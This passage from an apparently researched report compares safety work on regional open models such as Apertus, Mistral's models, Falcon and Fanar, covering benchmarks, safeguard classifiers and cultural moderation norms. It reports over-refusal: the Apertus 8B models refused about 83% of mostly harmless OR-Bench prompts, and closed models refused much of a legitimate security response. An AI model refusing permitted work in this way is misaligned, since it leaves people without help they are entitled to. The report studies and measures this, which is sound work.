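Neuwinger and colleagues had a judge model check the OR-Bench prompts and found that around 20% were harmful and so deserved a refusal. If the same share holds for the hard subset, the 8B model still refused at least three-quarters of the harmless prompts. In the group's own OR-Bench runs, Llama 3.1 8B refused under 5% of prompts, while Apertus 1.0 8B and 1.5 8B both refused about 83%, so the problem evidently didn't begin with version 1.5.

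Further training can fix much of this. The table shows four small models before and after the multilingual safety training that Neuwinger and colleagues developed.

| Model | Attack success | Refused harmless requests | School maths score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 1.0 8B | 10.3% → 1.4% | 10.3% → 6.3% | 63.3 → 51.4 |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | 2.3% → 1.3% | 23.2% → 6.0% | 80.2 → 72.4 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 21.5% → 2.9% | 2.7% → 19.8% | 83.0 → 76.2 |
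| Llama 3.1 8B | 15.9% → 2.0% | 4.5% → 5.3% | 84.0 → 68.5 |

Apertus 1.5 and Llama started with very different levels of safety but ended up almost equally safe. Llama still refused less often on OR-Bench afterwards (24.8% against 38.4%), while Apertus kept more of its maths ability. A group that only wants a small model that refuses harmful requests in many languages could therefore use either. The choice of training data matters more than whether the base model is regional.

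Neuwinger and both coauthors work at ETH Zurich, and one of them, Imanol Schlag, co-leads Apertus, so their paper isn't independent evidence. A brief search found no safety study based on Apertus from a team without ties to its developers, but it may have missed one.

### Limited capability as the main protection

Xu and colleagues say that the main defence against malicious use of Apertus is its limited capability, not its alignment. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can train it to stop refusing. Developers therefore need to ask what the model could do for a malicious user if it never refused.

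For each release candidate, the team made versions with refusals removed and tested how useful they would be for serious harms, including mass-casualty weapons and child sexual abuse. A bad result could block the release. Outside evaluators also had access to these versions, but the full review is available only on request.

The published scores for hazardous knowledge offer some support for the team's view. Among pretrained models, which haven't yet been trained to refuse, Apertus 1.5 8B scored 53.2%, compared with 54.3% for Llama 3.1 8B and 63.7% for Qwen3.5 9B. The 70B version scored 55.9%, compared with 70.0% for Qwen3.5 27B. Someone looking for dangerous expertise could already download a more knowledgeable model, so releasing Apertus probably added little risk of this kind. But a knowledge test can't fully measure how much practical help a model can give, and the risk will grow as the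 developers make Apertus more capable.

Limited capability also does little to prevent harms that require no expertise. Harassing someone in Romansh or Swiss German, for example, takes fluency, and Apertus is more fluent in those languages than other models. Refusals and separate filters still matter for such local harms, even if a determined user can get around them.

### Studies of the model's internal activity

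With version 1.5, the team launched Apertus Claritas, a public website that collects studies of what happens inside the Apertus models, including studies that failed. Xu and colleagues describe three of the findings.

One study tried to detect hallucinations, meaning false statements that a model presents as fact. These are a real problem for Apertus, whose 1.5 8B model gave false answers to 71.5% of the short factual questions in one test. The researchers trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity. The method had worked on Llama 3.1 8B but at first failed on Apertus 8B because the model's internal signals grew about a hundredfold towards the deeper layers. After the researchers rescaled the signals and fixed problems with numerical precision, the probe reached an AUC of 0.90, meaning it scores a randomly chosen hallucination higher than a randomly chosen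 correct statement 90% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

Llama was easier to use for this task because the probe worked on it without repairs. The benefit of studying Apertus was that the people who train it received the diagnosis and reconsidered one of their pretraining settings as a result.

Another set of probes can detect that the 8B model is about to get stuck repeating itself before the repetition appears in the text, most reliably from layer 15 of 32 onwards. Users of version 1.0 often complained that it broke down in long conversations, particularly when they switched languages. A service could use such a probe to interrupt the model early.

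In the third study, researchers suppressed the 8B model's internal direction for a high-resource language, and translation into related smaller languages such as Galician and Afrikaans got worse. Suppressing a smaller language's direction had almost no effect on the larger language. The model thus seems to rely on larger languages when translating into smaller related ones. The same may be true of refusals, in which case safety training in Dutch might improve refusals in Afrikaans, but the study covers only translation.

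As Xu and colleagues describe them, none of the three studies depends on full openness.

### Studying how unsafe behaviour develops

The stronger argument for a fully open model is that its checkpoints can show when an unsafe behaviour formed, and therefore what developers should change. If a model never learned what a Hausa insult means, it needs better pretraining data, but if it learned the meaning and was later trained to ignore it, the developers should change post-training.

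Comparing the 8B model's checkpoints shows that most of its over-refusal appeared during DPO. Someone with only the finished model might reasonably have blamed the charter, since charter training came last and used safety prompts.

The 8B model's score on ToxiGen, the test based on statements about minority groups, rose from 53.8 to 73.3 during reinforcement learning, even though that stage trained the model on maths, code, instruction following and puzzles, with no dedicated safety data. The model may have become less toxic as a side effect, or it may have become better at following the test's instructions. The checkpoints from before and after this stage are public, so other researchers can investigate.

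They can also examine the pretraining data. The Apertus team has separately published work on indexing that data and on tracing outputs to training examples. The 70B model is unusually large for this kind of study.

The Apertus team stores the full training state only at the end of each phase, because that state makes up about 90% of a checkpoint, and a full checkpoint of the 70B model takes up 1.2 terabytes. Outsiders can examine the smaller checkpoints in between, but they can't resume training from them exactly as the team would have.

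The record of what shaped Apertus also has gaps. Models such as Qwen, Gemma and Kimi wrote or judged many of the post-training examples for version 1.5. Researchers can read those examples but can't trace them to the private data used to train those models.

The value of Apertus for studying safety during training is still mostly unproven. The developers report scores for each training stage, but the search found no study that uses Apertus checkpoints to explain how a safety failure arose in a particular language.

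### Wrong identity, untested languages and cost

Apertus 1.5 sometimes names another company as its creator, especially in lower-resource languages, which version 1.0 didn't do. The team checked its post-training data and found nothing that gave the model another provider's identity. About 250,000 fine-tuning examples mention Apertus, mostly in background instructions, but none directly teach the model to answer questions about who made it. Xu and colleagues suspect that the error came from text generated by other models, which can pass on traits even after developers remove every explicit mention of them. The error is mostly harmless, but it suggests that Apertus may have picked up other behaviors that its developers didn't choose.

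Apertus 1.0 was pretrained on text in 1,811 languages, and its post-training covered 149. In version 1.5, the instruction and reasoning examples are concentrated in a few dozen languages, and the team hasn't evaluated the model's quality in the rest. Of the 3.7 million text examples used for fine-tuning, only about 16,000 teach refusals, and about 7,300 are in a dedicated set for African languages. Someone who wants to use Apertus for safety research in a small language should first check that the model can hold a sensible conversation in that language.

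Few groups have the compute to train such a model. The logged pretraining runs for version 1.5 took about 2 million GPU-hours, including 225,000 for the main 8B stages and 1.5 million for the main 70B stages. The project's total allocation was 9 million GPU-hours, which also covered experiments and post-training. The charter stage took 256 GPU-hours, an amount many university groups could obtain.

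This difference in cost limits what outsiders can learn from the open data. They can find the documents that seem to have caused a harmful behaviour in Apertus, but to prove that they did, they would have to remove those documents and train the model again. They will usually have to test the idea on a much smaller model instead, or persuade the Apertus team to include the experiment in its next training run.

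## Mistral: open weights from a European company

Mistral, a Paris company founded in 2023, trains language models from scratch and lets anyone download many of them. It offers European researchers permissive licences and some models small enough for a single GPU. But it publishes far less than the Apertus team does about training data and post-training, and there is little independent evidence on how safely its current models behave in French, German or Polish.

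### What Mistral releases

The current generation began in December 2025, when Mistral (2025) released three small Ministral 3 models and the much bigger Large 3. The table lists the main open models released since then. The larger ones use only some of their parameters for each token, which reduces the computation they need but not the memory.

| Model | Released | Parameters | Licence | Languages, according to Mistral |
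|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 | December 2025 | 3B, 8B, 14B | Apache 2.0 | Official EU languages (8B model) |
| Large 3 | December 2025 | 675B, 41B active | Apache 2.0 | Dozens |
| Small 4 | March 2026 | 119B, 6B active | Apache 2.0 | Dozens |
| Shieldstral | August 2026 | 3B | Apache 2.0 | 12 |
| Large 4 | October 2026 | About 1 trillion, 49B active | Mistral's own | More than 160 in the training data |

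A university group will mostly choose among the Ministral models. Even the compressed version of Large 4 needs four NVIDIA data-centre GPUs, according to Stanciuc's *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (2026). Small 4 is also too large for most academic hardware.

Large 4 has a more restrictive licence than the others. According to KIberblick's *Mistral Large 4* (2026), anyone may use, modify, retrain and redistribute it, but a company that sells access to hosted models needs a separate agreement for any commercial use. This should rarely affect researchers. Mistral's earlier *Modified MIT License* (2025) could have caused them more trouble because it excludes anyone whose company or employer has monthly revenue above $20 million. That would rule out researchers at large firms and, read literally, perhaps some at large universities.

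Some of Mistral's safety tools are closed. Mistral offers its Moderation 2 classifier as a hosted service, so outsiders can send it text but can't retrain it. Hosted models also disappear quickly. By November 2026, Mistral's *Models Overview* listed Large 3 among deprecated and retired models, less than a year after its release, though downloaded copies still work.

### What it says about training

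Mistral's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) is a five-page form about the data behind Ministral 3 8B. It reports more than 10 trillion tokens of text and names one public dataset, Common Crawl, a very large collection of web pages. The remaining entries are general descriptions, such as academic datasets, government documents, material from unnamed suppliers and data from users of Mistral's other services who had not opted out. Mistral's Small 3.1 and Medium 3 models generated some of the text. Mistral promises "broad representation" of the EU's official languages but gives no amount for any of them.

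If Ministral fails to recognise a Dutch slur, a researcher can't tell from this summary whether the word was rare in the training text or a filter removed it. Mistral uses safety classifiers to remove illegal content from its data, which could also remove hateful text that a model needs to see to recognise it later.

The larger models come with even less information. For Large 3, the European Open Source AI Index found open weights but no paper, training code, or information on pretraining or fine-tuning data. NVIDIA's *Mistral Small 4 119B A6B* lists the collection of that model's training data as undisclosed. When Mistral previewed Large 4 in early October 2026, it promised to share its post-training methods as it worked towards releasing the weights. When it released them three weeks later, it had not yet published a detailed technical report.

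Mistral publishes both the pretrained and post-trained versions of some models, including Ministral 3 8B and Large 3. A researcher can give both versions the same French prompts and see what post-training changed overall. Unlike a comparison of the intermediate Apertus models, this can't show which stage of post-training caused a change.

Mistral's *Model weights*, an older documentation page, describes the company's open models as "not tuned for safety" so that users can test and refine moderation for their own purposes. The models on that page date from mid-2025 or earlier, and the description no longer fits Mistral's whole range. The company now promotes Large 4's built-in guardrails, which it designed to distinguish defensive security work from attacks.

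### Safety results

Mistral's main published test of those guardrails uses the cybersecurity prompts from three existing sets of harmful requests. Large 4 refused 96.6% of them on average, compared with 94% for Kimi K3, 87% for GLM-5.3, 84% for Gemma 4 31B and 51% for DeepSeek V4 Pro. This is a good result, but it covers only cybersecurity, and Mistral ran the test itself and reported no results by language. Mistral has acknowledged that Large 4 could make it easier to attack other people's systems, and it plans to tighten the safeguards in the coming months. As KIberblick points out, people who run their own copy get such improvements only if they install a new version.

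The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), an outside assessment, was much less favourable. Seven experts graded nine AI companies on 37 indicators, and Mistral came last with an F and a score of 0.33 out of 4.3. The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale risks from AI, gives considerable weight to catastrophic risk and company governance. The section on current harms, which includes safety benchmarks, is closer to what a local researcher needs. Mistral also got an F in that section, compared with a C for Google DeepMind and OpenAI, a C- for Alibaba Cloud and a D- for Meta.

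These grades apply to companies, so they are weak evidence of how Ministral 3 8B would respond to a harmful request in Italian. The current-harms section also covers matters such as user privacy and military use. The institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026, before Mistral released Shieldstral or Large 4, and Mistral was one of four companies that didn't answer its survey. Still, the panel told Mistral to improve its weak results on safety benchmarks and to publish a full safety framework.

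The best government evidence on multilingual behaviour is still the safety institutes' joint test, in which an older Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2 both did well in French. Comparing Ministral 3 with Llama, Gemma and Qwen models of similar size, using the same prompts in several European languages, would be cheap to run and more useful than any of these results.

### A safeguard model that takes its rules in plain language

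Mistral's most useful release for local safety work may be Shieldstral, a safeguard model built on the smallest Ministral 3 model. Users write a yes-or-no question for it to answer, such as whether a text promotes violence, and can add instructions about context and strictness. Most other safeguard models learn a fixed list of harms.

*Shieldstral* (2026), the technical report, explains how the model turns its answer into a score. It produces one number for "yes", z_yes, and another for "no", z_no. The score is

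s = exp(z_yes) / [exp(z_yes) + exp(z_no)].

If the two numbers are equal, the score is 0.5, which is also the default threshold. If "yes" is ahead by 2, the score is about 0.88.

The training data contains about 54 million examples, most of them from public safety datasets that Mistral converted into this question format. Another 4.4 million come from a language model that rewrote harmless texts so that they broke one rule but not a similar one. If a rewritten text described an assault but no kidnapping, for instance, Shieldstral learned to answer "yes" to a question about violence and "no" to one about kidnapping. This is meant to teach it to follow the question rather than just react to unpleasant content.

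In principle, a researcher could use this to test for a local harm without collecting thousands of labelled examples. They could explain in the instructions that "banana" is an insult in parts of Southeast Asia, then ask whether a post uses it that way. Mistral reports an F1 score of 91.3% on rules it wrote separately from the training rules. However, language models generated that test, and its categories are broad, such as physical violence, so the score doesn't show whether a written explanation can make up for missing cultural knowledge.

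The model card, Mistral's *Shieldstral 1.0 3B*, includes results on two multilingual datasets, PolyGuard and RTP-LX. The table gives F1 scores.

| Safeguard model | PolyGuard, prompts | PolyGuard, responses | RTP-LX, prompts | RTP-LX, completions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shieldstral 3B | 84.6 | 78.3 | 70.3 | 93.5 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 84.3 | 78.1 | 67.3 | 93.9 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B | 83.0 | 80.0 | 83.9 | 94.6 |
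| Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety 4B | 80.5 | 75.3 | 86.1 | 95.9 |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 62.1 | 54.6 | 43.9 | 66.5 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 33.8 | 31.8 | 36.7 | 79.0 |

Shieldstral performs about as well as Alibaba's Qwen3Guard at less than half the size, which matters to a group with one modest GPU. On RTP-LX prompts, it is well behind the OpenAI and NVIDIA models, and NVIDIA's is only slightly larger than Shieldstral. Its large lead over ShieldGemma is probably exaggerated, because Mistral tested ShieldGemma at a threshold of 0.5 and SEA-SafeguardBench found that ShieldGemma works best at around 0.1.

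Shieldstral officially supports English, French, Spanish, German, Italian, Portuguese, Dutch, Russian, Chinese, Japanese, Korean and Arabic, but not Polish, Romanian, Greek or most other official EU languages. Mistral gives only averages across languages and warns that reliability varies between them. It says in *Introducing Shieldstral* (2026) that it is still working on multilingual coverage.

### How researchers have used Mistral models

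Mistral 7B, released in 2023, became a standard test model in English-language safety research. It was small enough for a 16 GB GPU, its Apache 2.0 licence allowed almost any use, and its weak safety training left plenty of room for improvement. HarmBench, an American team's 2024 comparison of attacks and defences, included it. Another largely American group used it and Llama 3 8B that year to develop "circuit breakers", a form of training that disrupts a model's internal activity when the model begins to produce harmful content.

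The Allen Institute for AI also fine-tuned Mistral 7B into WildGuard, an English safeguard model that labels harmful prompts, harmful responses and refusals. WildGuard still performs fairly well. In Mistral's own tests of refusal detection, it scored 88.6 on its developers' benchmark, against 90.3 for Shieldstral. None of these projects depended on Mistral being French, and a similarly small, permissively licensed model from elsewhere would have served the same purpose.

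Researchers have also used Mistral models for safety work on European languages, but often as one option among several. PolyGuard, for example, provides safeguard models for 17 languages, including French, German and Polish, built on both Qwen2.5 and an earlier Ministral. The review by Krasnodębska and colleagues found both French and Mistral well represented in multilingual safety work, but that doesn't show that anyone chose Mistral to study France.

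We found no study that builds on a Mistral model to examine harms specific to French society, such as coded insults in French politics or the suburbs of Paris, though we could easily have missed work published only in French. Still, Singlish has a more detailed example of local safety training on a regional model than French seems to have.

### Polish models and their classifiers

Bielik, a family of Polish models, is a clearer case of regional reuse. The SpeakLeash foundation and Cyfronet, a university computing centre in Kraków, made the first Bielik model in 2024 by continuing to pretrain Mistral 7B on Polish text. For the next version, they duplicated some of Mistral 7B's layers to make an 11-billion-parameter model and trained it further. Bielik's main models therefore descend from Mistral 7B, but two smaller ones from 2025 start from Alibaba's Qwen2.5.

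Bielik Guard, the project's safety classifier, is based on neither. Its developers fine-tuned two Polish versions of RoBERTa, an older type of model that classifies text but doesn't write it. The classifiers have only 0.1 and 0.5 billion parameters. The developers trained them on nearly 6,900 Polish texts that volunteers had labelled for hate and aggression, vulgarity, sexual content, crime and self-harm.

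The larger version of Bielik Guard reached an F1 score of about 0.79 on the developers' test set. On real user prompts, about 78% of the texts that the smaller version flagged were harmful, and it flagged only 0.6% of the harmless ones. For HerBERT-PL-Guard, another Polish classifier of the same size, the figures were about 32% and 4.7%. Bielik Guard's developers made this comparison themselves, and the two classifiers define harm differently. These percentages don't show how much harmful text each classifier missed.

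PLLuM, a government-funded family of Polish models, has a similar mix of foreign bases, including Llama 3.1 and Mistral's Nemo and Mixtral. Its developers describe about 77,000 instruction examples and 100,000 preference examples. These totals cover general behaviour as well as safety, so they can't be compared directly with the number of labelled texts for Bielik Guard.

A PLLuM model has also served as the base for a safety classifier. PL-Guard, a 2025 paper on a Polish safety benchmark, compares classifiers fine-tuned from two large models of American origin, Llama Guard 3 and a PLLuM model that adapts Llama to Polish, and from HerBERT, a small text-reading model trained on Polish from the start. HerBERT did best overall, particularly on text altered to confuse the classifiers. HerBERT can't generate answers, though, so research on how a chatbot refuses requests in Polish still needs a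 model like Bielik or PLLuM.

### Does a European developer matter?

Mistral argues that open weights from a European company matter, mainly because customers fear losing access. Nolan (2026), in *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model*, reports that a US export-control order made Anthropic suspend two models for nearly three weeks in June 2026. A safety study that relied on either model would have stopped too. Pierre Stock, Mistral's vice president of science, says nobody can cut off access to published weights in this way.

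That is a good reason to prefer open weights, but it applies equally to a downloaded copy of Llama, Gemma or Qwen. Stock adds that China might restrict exports of future models and that a developer could alter a model to leak a company's secrets. Export restrictions would affect new releases more than existing copies. Tampering is hard to rule out for any model whose training is private, including Mistral's. Mistral offers models from the Chinese companies Z.ai and DeepSeek on its own platform, so it evidently considers them acceptable for at least some customers.

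Open weights also help when a closed model refuses legitimate research. Nolan describes how staff at Hugging Face, which hosts open models, tried to use Anthropic's models in July 2026 to respond to a break-in. The models refused much of the work, so the team switched to an open model from Z.ai.

Licensing gives Mistral only a small advantage. Apache 2.0 is more permissive than Meta's Llama licence, but gpt-oss and many Qwen models use Apache 2.0 too. European regulation doesn't set Mistral apart much either, because foreign companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU must also publish a summary of their training data.

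A model's origin can still matter for practical reasons. A French hospital or a German ministry may refuse to let researchers process its records with a Chinese model, however good that model's safety results are. If Mistral's model is the one it will accept, the researchers can study real local use that they could not otherwise see. They would first need to measure the model's safety in their own language, since Mistral has not published those results.

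## Falcon and other Arabic models

Falcon is a family of models from the Technology Innovation Institute (TII), a government research institute in Abu Dhabi. TII added Arabic late, and most Arabic safety work uses other models: Jais, also from the UAE, ALLaM from Saudi Arabia, Fanar from Qatar, and general models such as Gemma and Qwen. Qatar's FanarGuard, a moderation filter, checks whether an answer is harmful and whether it fits Arab norms, which raises the question of who decides those norms.

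### How Falcon learned Arabic

TII trained its early Falcon models mainly on English and other European languages. Even Falcon 3 7B was pretrained without any Arabic. The UAE already had an Arabic model, Jais, which the technology company G42, a university in Abu Dhabi and the American chipmaker Cerebras introduced in 2023 (The National, 2025). TII announced Falcon Arabic in May 2025, and an adviser to the UAE's president said he was proud to "finally bring Arabic to Falcon" (Inc. Arabia, *Abu Dhabi's TII Launches Arabic Version Of Its Falcon LLM*).

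Boussaha, Alyafeai and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Falcon3-7B Language Model for Arabic*, describe how they did it:

1. They added 32,768 Arabic tokens to the tokeniser. The old one split an average Arabic word into 4.5 tokens, while the new one needs 2.2, slightly fewer than Llama or Qwen.
2. They gave each new token a starting embedding, the list of numbers that represents it inside the model.
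3. They continued pretraining on 566 billion tokens, about 39% of them Arabic. Starting with 30% Arabic, or even 10%, made training unstable, so they began with English alone and raised the Arabic share gradually to 45%.
4. They fine-tuned the model on 4.3 million examples, 55% of them Arabic, and then used DPO.

For step 2, the embedding of a new token t is a weighted average of the embeddings of existing tokens s with similar meanings:

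e(t) = Σ sim(s, t) · e(s) / Σ sim(s, t),

where sim measures how close two tokens are. A new token for "school" thus starts near the tokens the model already uses for that idea, instead of at a random point.

The pretraining took 3.4 days on 32 GPU servers. The resulting chat model averaged 68.3 on seven Arabic tests, against 59.8 for Qwen2.5 7B and 55.4 for Llama 3.1 8B. Its average on English tests was 42.2, well below the 53.1 of the original Falcon 3 chat model.

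TII released a successor, Falcon-H1 Arabic, in January 2026. It comes in sizes of 3, 7 and 34 billion parameters and can process up to 256,000 tokens at once, according to Middle East AI News' *TII announces new Arabic AI model family*. TII added Egyptian, Levantine, Gulf and Maghrebi text to the formal Arabic in its training data, according to Khaleej Times' *Why teaching Arabic to AI is hard*. The model is easy to confuse with Falcon-H1R 7B, a separate model released at about the same time, which TII's *Big leap for UAE's homegrown AI* (2026) also covers. The main independent safety test used Falcon-H1R.

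The general Falcon-H1 models use TII's Falcon licence, which adapts the permissive Apache 2.0 licence and adds an acceptable-use policy. People may modify and redistribute the models if they follow that policy. The first Falcon Arabic model was not available for download at launch, and Middle East AI News reported in *Falcon 3 LLM series gets first Arabic model* that the model might get a special licence.

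### Safety in TII's own tests

Boussaha and colleagues describe no separate safety stage in the training of Falcon Arabic, and they warn that the model may produce toxic, biased or unsafe content. Any refusals it gives probably come from the general instruction and preference data.

The only safety test in the Falcon Arabic evaluation is AraTrust, a set of 522 human-written Arabic multiple-choice questions about safety and truthfulness. The Falcon Arabic chat model scored 82.6, compared with 86.9 for ALLaM 7B, 80.7 for Qwen2.5 7B, 79.7 for a 13B Jais model and 75.6 for Llama 3.1 8B. Before post-training, Falcon Arabic had scored 85.4. AraTrust was the only one of the seven Arabic tests on which post-training lowered the score.

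AraTrust is weak evidence about refusals because its multiple-choice questions test whether a model can recognise the right answer, not what it would write if someone asked for help with a crime.

### Arabic safety datasets

Several larger datasets test models with open requests. They vary a good deal in how much of their text began in Arabic.

| Dataset | Size | Origin | Varieties of Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|
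| AraTrust | 522 multiple-choice questions | Written by people | Not labelled |
| AraSafe | 12,141 prompts, 1,254 harmful | Typed by Arabic speakers into a web page | Several, unlabelled |
| Arabic safeguard dataset | About 5,800 prompts | 2,700 adapted from a Chinese set, 3,100 on regional topics | Several, unlabelled |
| FanarGuard's cultural benchmark | 1,008 prompts, 1,448 answers | Mostly real user prompts | Not labelled |
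| SalamahBench | 8,270 prompts, each in six varieties | Mostly existing datasets, many translated from English | Formal, Egyptian, Syrian, Lebanese, Saudi, Moroccan |

The third row has the most material on regional politics and religion. *Arabic Dataset for LLM Safeguard Evaluation* (2024) describes 1,024 sensitive questions covering 22 Arabic-speaking countries. Each has a direct, an indirect and a harmless form, and together these make up the 3,100 regional prompts. The dataset paper credits them to a native speaker with deep knowledge of the region, but *Jais 2* (2026), a report on the newest Jais models, credits 22 native speakers.

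*Jais 2* also disputes the dataset paper's main finding, that models are much more vulnerable in Arabic than in English. The Jais team repeated the test with the same judge, GPT-4o, had people check a random sample of answers, and found that the judge had often marked safe answers as harmful. The Jais developers have an interest in this conclusion, but two of them, Yuxia Wang and Preslav Nakov, also worked on the dataset. The Japanese judge in the safety institutes' joint test made the opposite error and missed about half of the harmful answers. Researchers working in Arabic therefore can't assume they know whether an automated judge will overcount or undercount harm.

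### Scores by model and dialect

Abdelnasser, Alharbi and colleagues (2026) made the broadest comparison in *SalamahBench*. They combined nine existing datasets, added 100 defamation prompts and had people check that every prompt was harmful. They then used Google's Gemini to translate the formal Arabic into five regional varieties. Unlike the earlier datasets, *SalamahBench* keeps the request constant while the dialect changes.

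The table gives the attack success rate averaged over eleven types of harm. Karnak is an Egyptian model.

| Model | Formal Arabic | Range across five dialects |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 1.3% | 3.4–5.9% |
| Falcon-H1R 7B | 4.5% | Not tested |
| ALLaM 2 7B | 7.4% | 5.8–8.3% |
| Fanar 1 9B | 10.3% | Not tested |
| Fanar 2 27B | 11.4% | 12.5–13.6% |
| Karnak 41B | 21.5% | 24.1–26.6% |
| Jais 2 8B | 26.1% | Not tested |

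Qwen, the Chinese model, had the lowest rate of unsafe responses in formal Arabic, and no Arabic model had a lower rate in any dialect. Qwen's rate was higher in every dialect than in formal Arabic, mainly because of requests to copy protected material, where it rose from 3.0% to between 17.5% and 33.1%. ALLaM's overall rate barely changed. Karnak did worse in all five dialects than in formal Arabic, and its rate for requests about weapons of mass destruction rose from 42.9% to between 50.2% and 59.3%.

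Falcon's lead over the older Fanar also comes largely from copyright. If every prompt counts equally, both models score 5.6%. Falcon did worse than Fanar on sexual content (10.0% against 0.7%) and hate speech (7.9% against 3.3%), where local norms matter more than in copyright. Falcon also refused 94.6% of all prompts, according to a classifier that was right about refusals only 73% of the time. SalamahBench contains no harmless prompts, so it can't show whether Falcon refuses those too.

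Abdelnasser and colleagues used Alibaba's Qwen3Guard to judge the answers, including those from Alibaba's own Qwen. They checked its judgments against human labels on 1,440 answers from ALLaM, Fanar and Karnak, but none from Qwen, Falcon or Jais. Qwen3Guard caught 89% of the unsafe answers, compared with 23% for Llama Guard 4 and 7% for PolyGuard. Qwen3Guard's true rate is probably lower, because they drew about half of the sample from answers that at least one safeguard had flagged, so unsafe answers that every safeguard missed are under-represented.

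Native speakers have so far checked only a sample of the Egyptian translations. The models also wrote 98.5% of the 1,440 checked answers in formal Arabic, whatever dialect the user had written in, so the benchmark tests whether models understand harmful requests in dialect but provides almost no evidence about harmful text that models write in dialect.

### How FanarGuard works

FanarGuard, developed at the Qatar Computing Research Institute, is part of the Fanar chat system. It gives each pair of prompt and response two scores from 1 to 5, one for harmlessness and one for cultural fit. In *FanarGuard*, Fatehkia, Altinisik and Sencar (2025) give the example of a user who asks whether it is all right to eat frog meat. An ordinary safeguard would accept a yes, although that answer conflicts with dietary norms in many Arab societies.

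The safety examples come from public English datasets, which the team translated into Arabic with Google Translate because language models often refuse to translate harmful text. For the cultural examples, language models generated roughly 22,000 prompts on sensitive topics such as polygamy, abortion and blasphemy laws. Other models answered them under instructions to respect either Arab and Middle Eastern values or Western liberal values. The team also added existing safety examples that seemed culturally relevant.

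Judges from a panel of four language models (two versions of Qwen, one Gemma and one Command R+) then rated the answers. The team combined the ratings j₁ to jₙ differently for the two scores:

harmlessness = (j₁ + … + jₙ) / n

cultural fit = min(j₁, …, jₙ)

If four judges score an answer 5, 5, 4 and 2, the average is 4 but the minimum is 2. When the minimum is used, a single judge's objection is enough to mark the answer as culturally unsuitable.

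After balancing high and low scores, the team had 468,000 examples for harmlessness and 434,000 for cultural fit. The paper's summary and *Fanar 2.0* (2026), the report on the wider system, say that all 468,000 examples have both labels, which doesn't match these totals.

Fatehkia and colleagues trained three versions, based on RoBERTa, Google's Gemma 2 2B, and an internal Fanar model that the institute had built by continuing to pretrain Gemma 3 4B. The table compares their average F1 scores on five public safety tests with those of other safeguards.

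| Safeguard | Parameters | English | Arabic translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| FanarGuard, RoBERTa | 0.4B | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| FanarGuard, Gemma 2 | 2B | 0.84 | 0.82 |
| FanarGuard, Fanar | 4B | 0.83 | 0.82 |
| PolyGuard, Ministral | 8B | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 8B | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| ShieldGemma | 9B | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| WildGuard | 7B | 0.86 | 0.57 |

FanarGuard matches larger multilingual filters in Arabic, while WildGuard, a good English filter, does badly. The regional base made no visible difference on these tests, since ordinary Gemma 2 did as well with half the parameters. The comparison leaves out Qwen3Guard, the strongest judge in SalamahBench.

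The cultural benchmark consists mostly of prompts from Fanar's logs where users had complained that an answer didn't fit their culture. Three annotators rated answers to these prompts. The 4B FanarGuard differed from the annotators' average by 0.79 points and the 2B version by 0.81, while the annotators differed from one another by 0.80. Fatehkia and colleagues conclude that the filter agrees with people better than people agree with each other.

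That conclusion is too strong, because the paper compared the filter with the average of three people but each person with the average of only two, which is a noisier target. On a measure of consistency where 1 is perfect agreement, people scored 0.64 and the filter 0.54. The cultural data still clearly helped, since versions trained without it were off by more than a point.

An outside check by Abdelnasser and colleagues was less favourable. FanarGuard labelled 84% of 120 answers correctly, but calling every answer safe would have scored 80%. It found only 7 of the 24 unsafe answers.

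The benchmark also provides some evidence that regional chat models give more culturally appropriate answers. About 20% of answers from Fanar and ALLaM scored below 3 for cultural fit, compared with 30–37% for GPT-4o, Qwen and Gemma. Fanar achieved this even though the prompts were chosen largely because its earlier answers had upset users.

### Who decides which norms count?

Fatehkia and colleagues argue that a model without cultural training isn't neutral, because its pretraining text is mostly English and carries Western assumptions. If every model enforces somebody's norms, an institute in Doha has a better claim to choose them for users in Qatar than a company in California does. The team also started from user complaints rather than a ministry's list. A state-backed model has a further reason to reflect local law. In a country that prosecutes blasphemy, someone could go to prison for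 following the model's advice that a post mocking religion is harmless.

This last argument supports telling people what the law is, but it doesn't require a model to approve of the law or suppress criticism of it. FanarGuard's rules go further than providing information. Its topic list includes secularism, apostasy, male guardianship laws, Islamic government and freedom of expression. The judges' instructions reserve the top score for neutral facts and answers that respect or uphold religious and social values. An answer that "balances conflicting values without clear deference to regional norms" gets a 3.

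If a Saudi woman asks for the arguments for and against male guardianship, a fair summary fits the description of a 3, and an essay in favour of abolishing it could get a 1. Services choose their own threshold, so a strict one could block both. Many people in Arab countries hold reformist, secular or minority religious views, and a filter like this could mark those views as foreign to their own culture. Political refusals in Chinese models raise a similar worry.

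The judges are also told to consider respect for Arab culture and Islamic values when they score harmlessness, so a service that used the harmlessness score and ignored the cultural score would still apply some of the same norms.

It is also unclear whose norms the filter has learned. Fatehkia and colleagues deliberately ignore differences between Arab societies. Two of their three annotators live in Egypt and one in Sudan, and all three have doctorates. *Tahakom LLM Guidelines and Recipes* (2025), from a Saudi model project, says that Arabic tests often treat the Arab world as culturally uniform and neglect the Gulf. Its 350 questions on Saudi culture, 270 of them newly written, test knowledge of customs rather than how a model should handle dissent.

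SalamahBench, by contrast, keeps only harmful prompts, and it excludes the Arabic safeguard dataset's prompts on political topics, human rights and regional disputes because it classes them as not harmful. A model could therefore refuse every political question without affecting its score. Neither benchmark can distinguish cultural safety from censorship, and we found no published test that does.

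FanarGuard's materials suggest how to build such a test. The language models that labelled its training data marked answers down for supporting views that conflict with regional values. The human annotators used a different scale, which mostly concerned whether an answer was disrespectful or offensive. A polite case for secularism could score badly on the first scale and well on the second. To vary opinion and tone separately, researchers could write polite and insulting versions of answers that support a law and answers that criticise it. A filter that protects people from insult should accept the polite criticism. If it blocks polite criticism about as often as insulting criticism, it is suppressing an opinion. The test's annotators would need to include women, religious minorities and people from several countries, or the test would reflect the same narrow view of what is acceptable.

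Outsiders can at least examine the existing rules, because Fatehkia and colleagues published their topics and instructions, as the Apertus team did with its charter.

### Why so little safety research builds on Falcon

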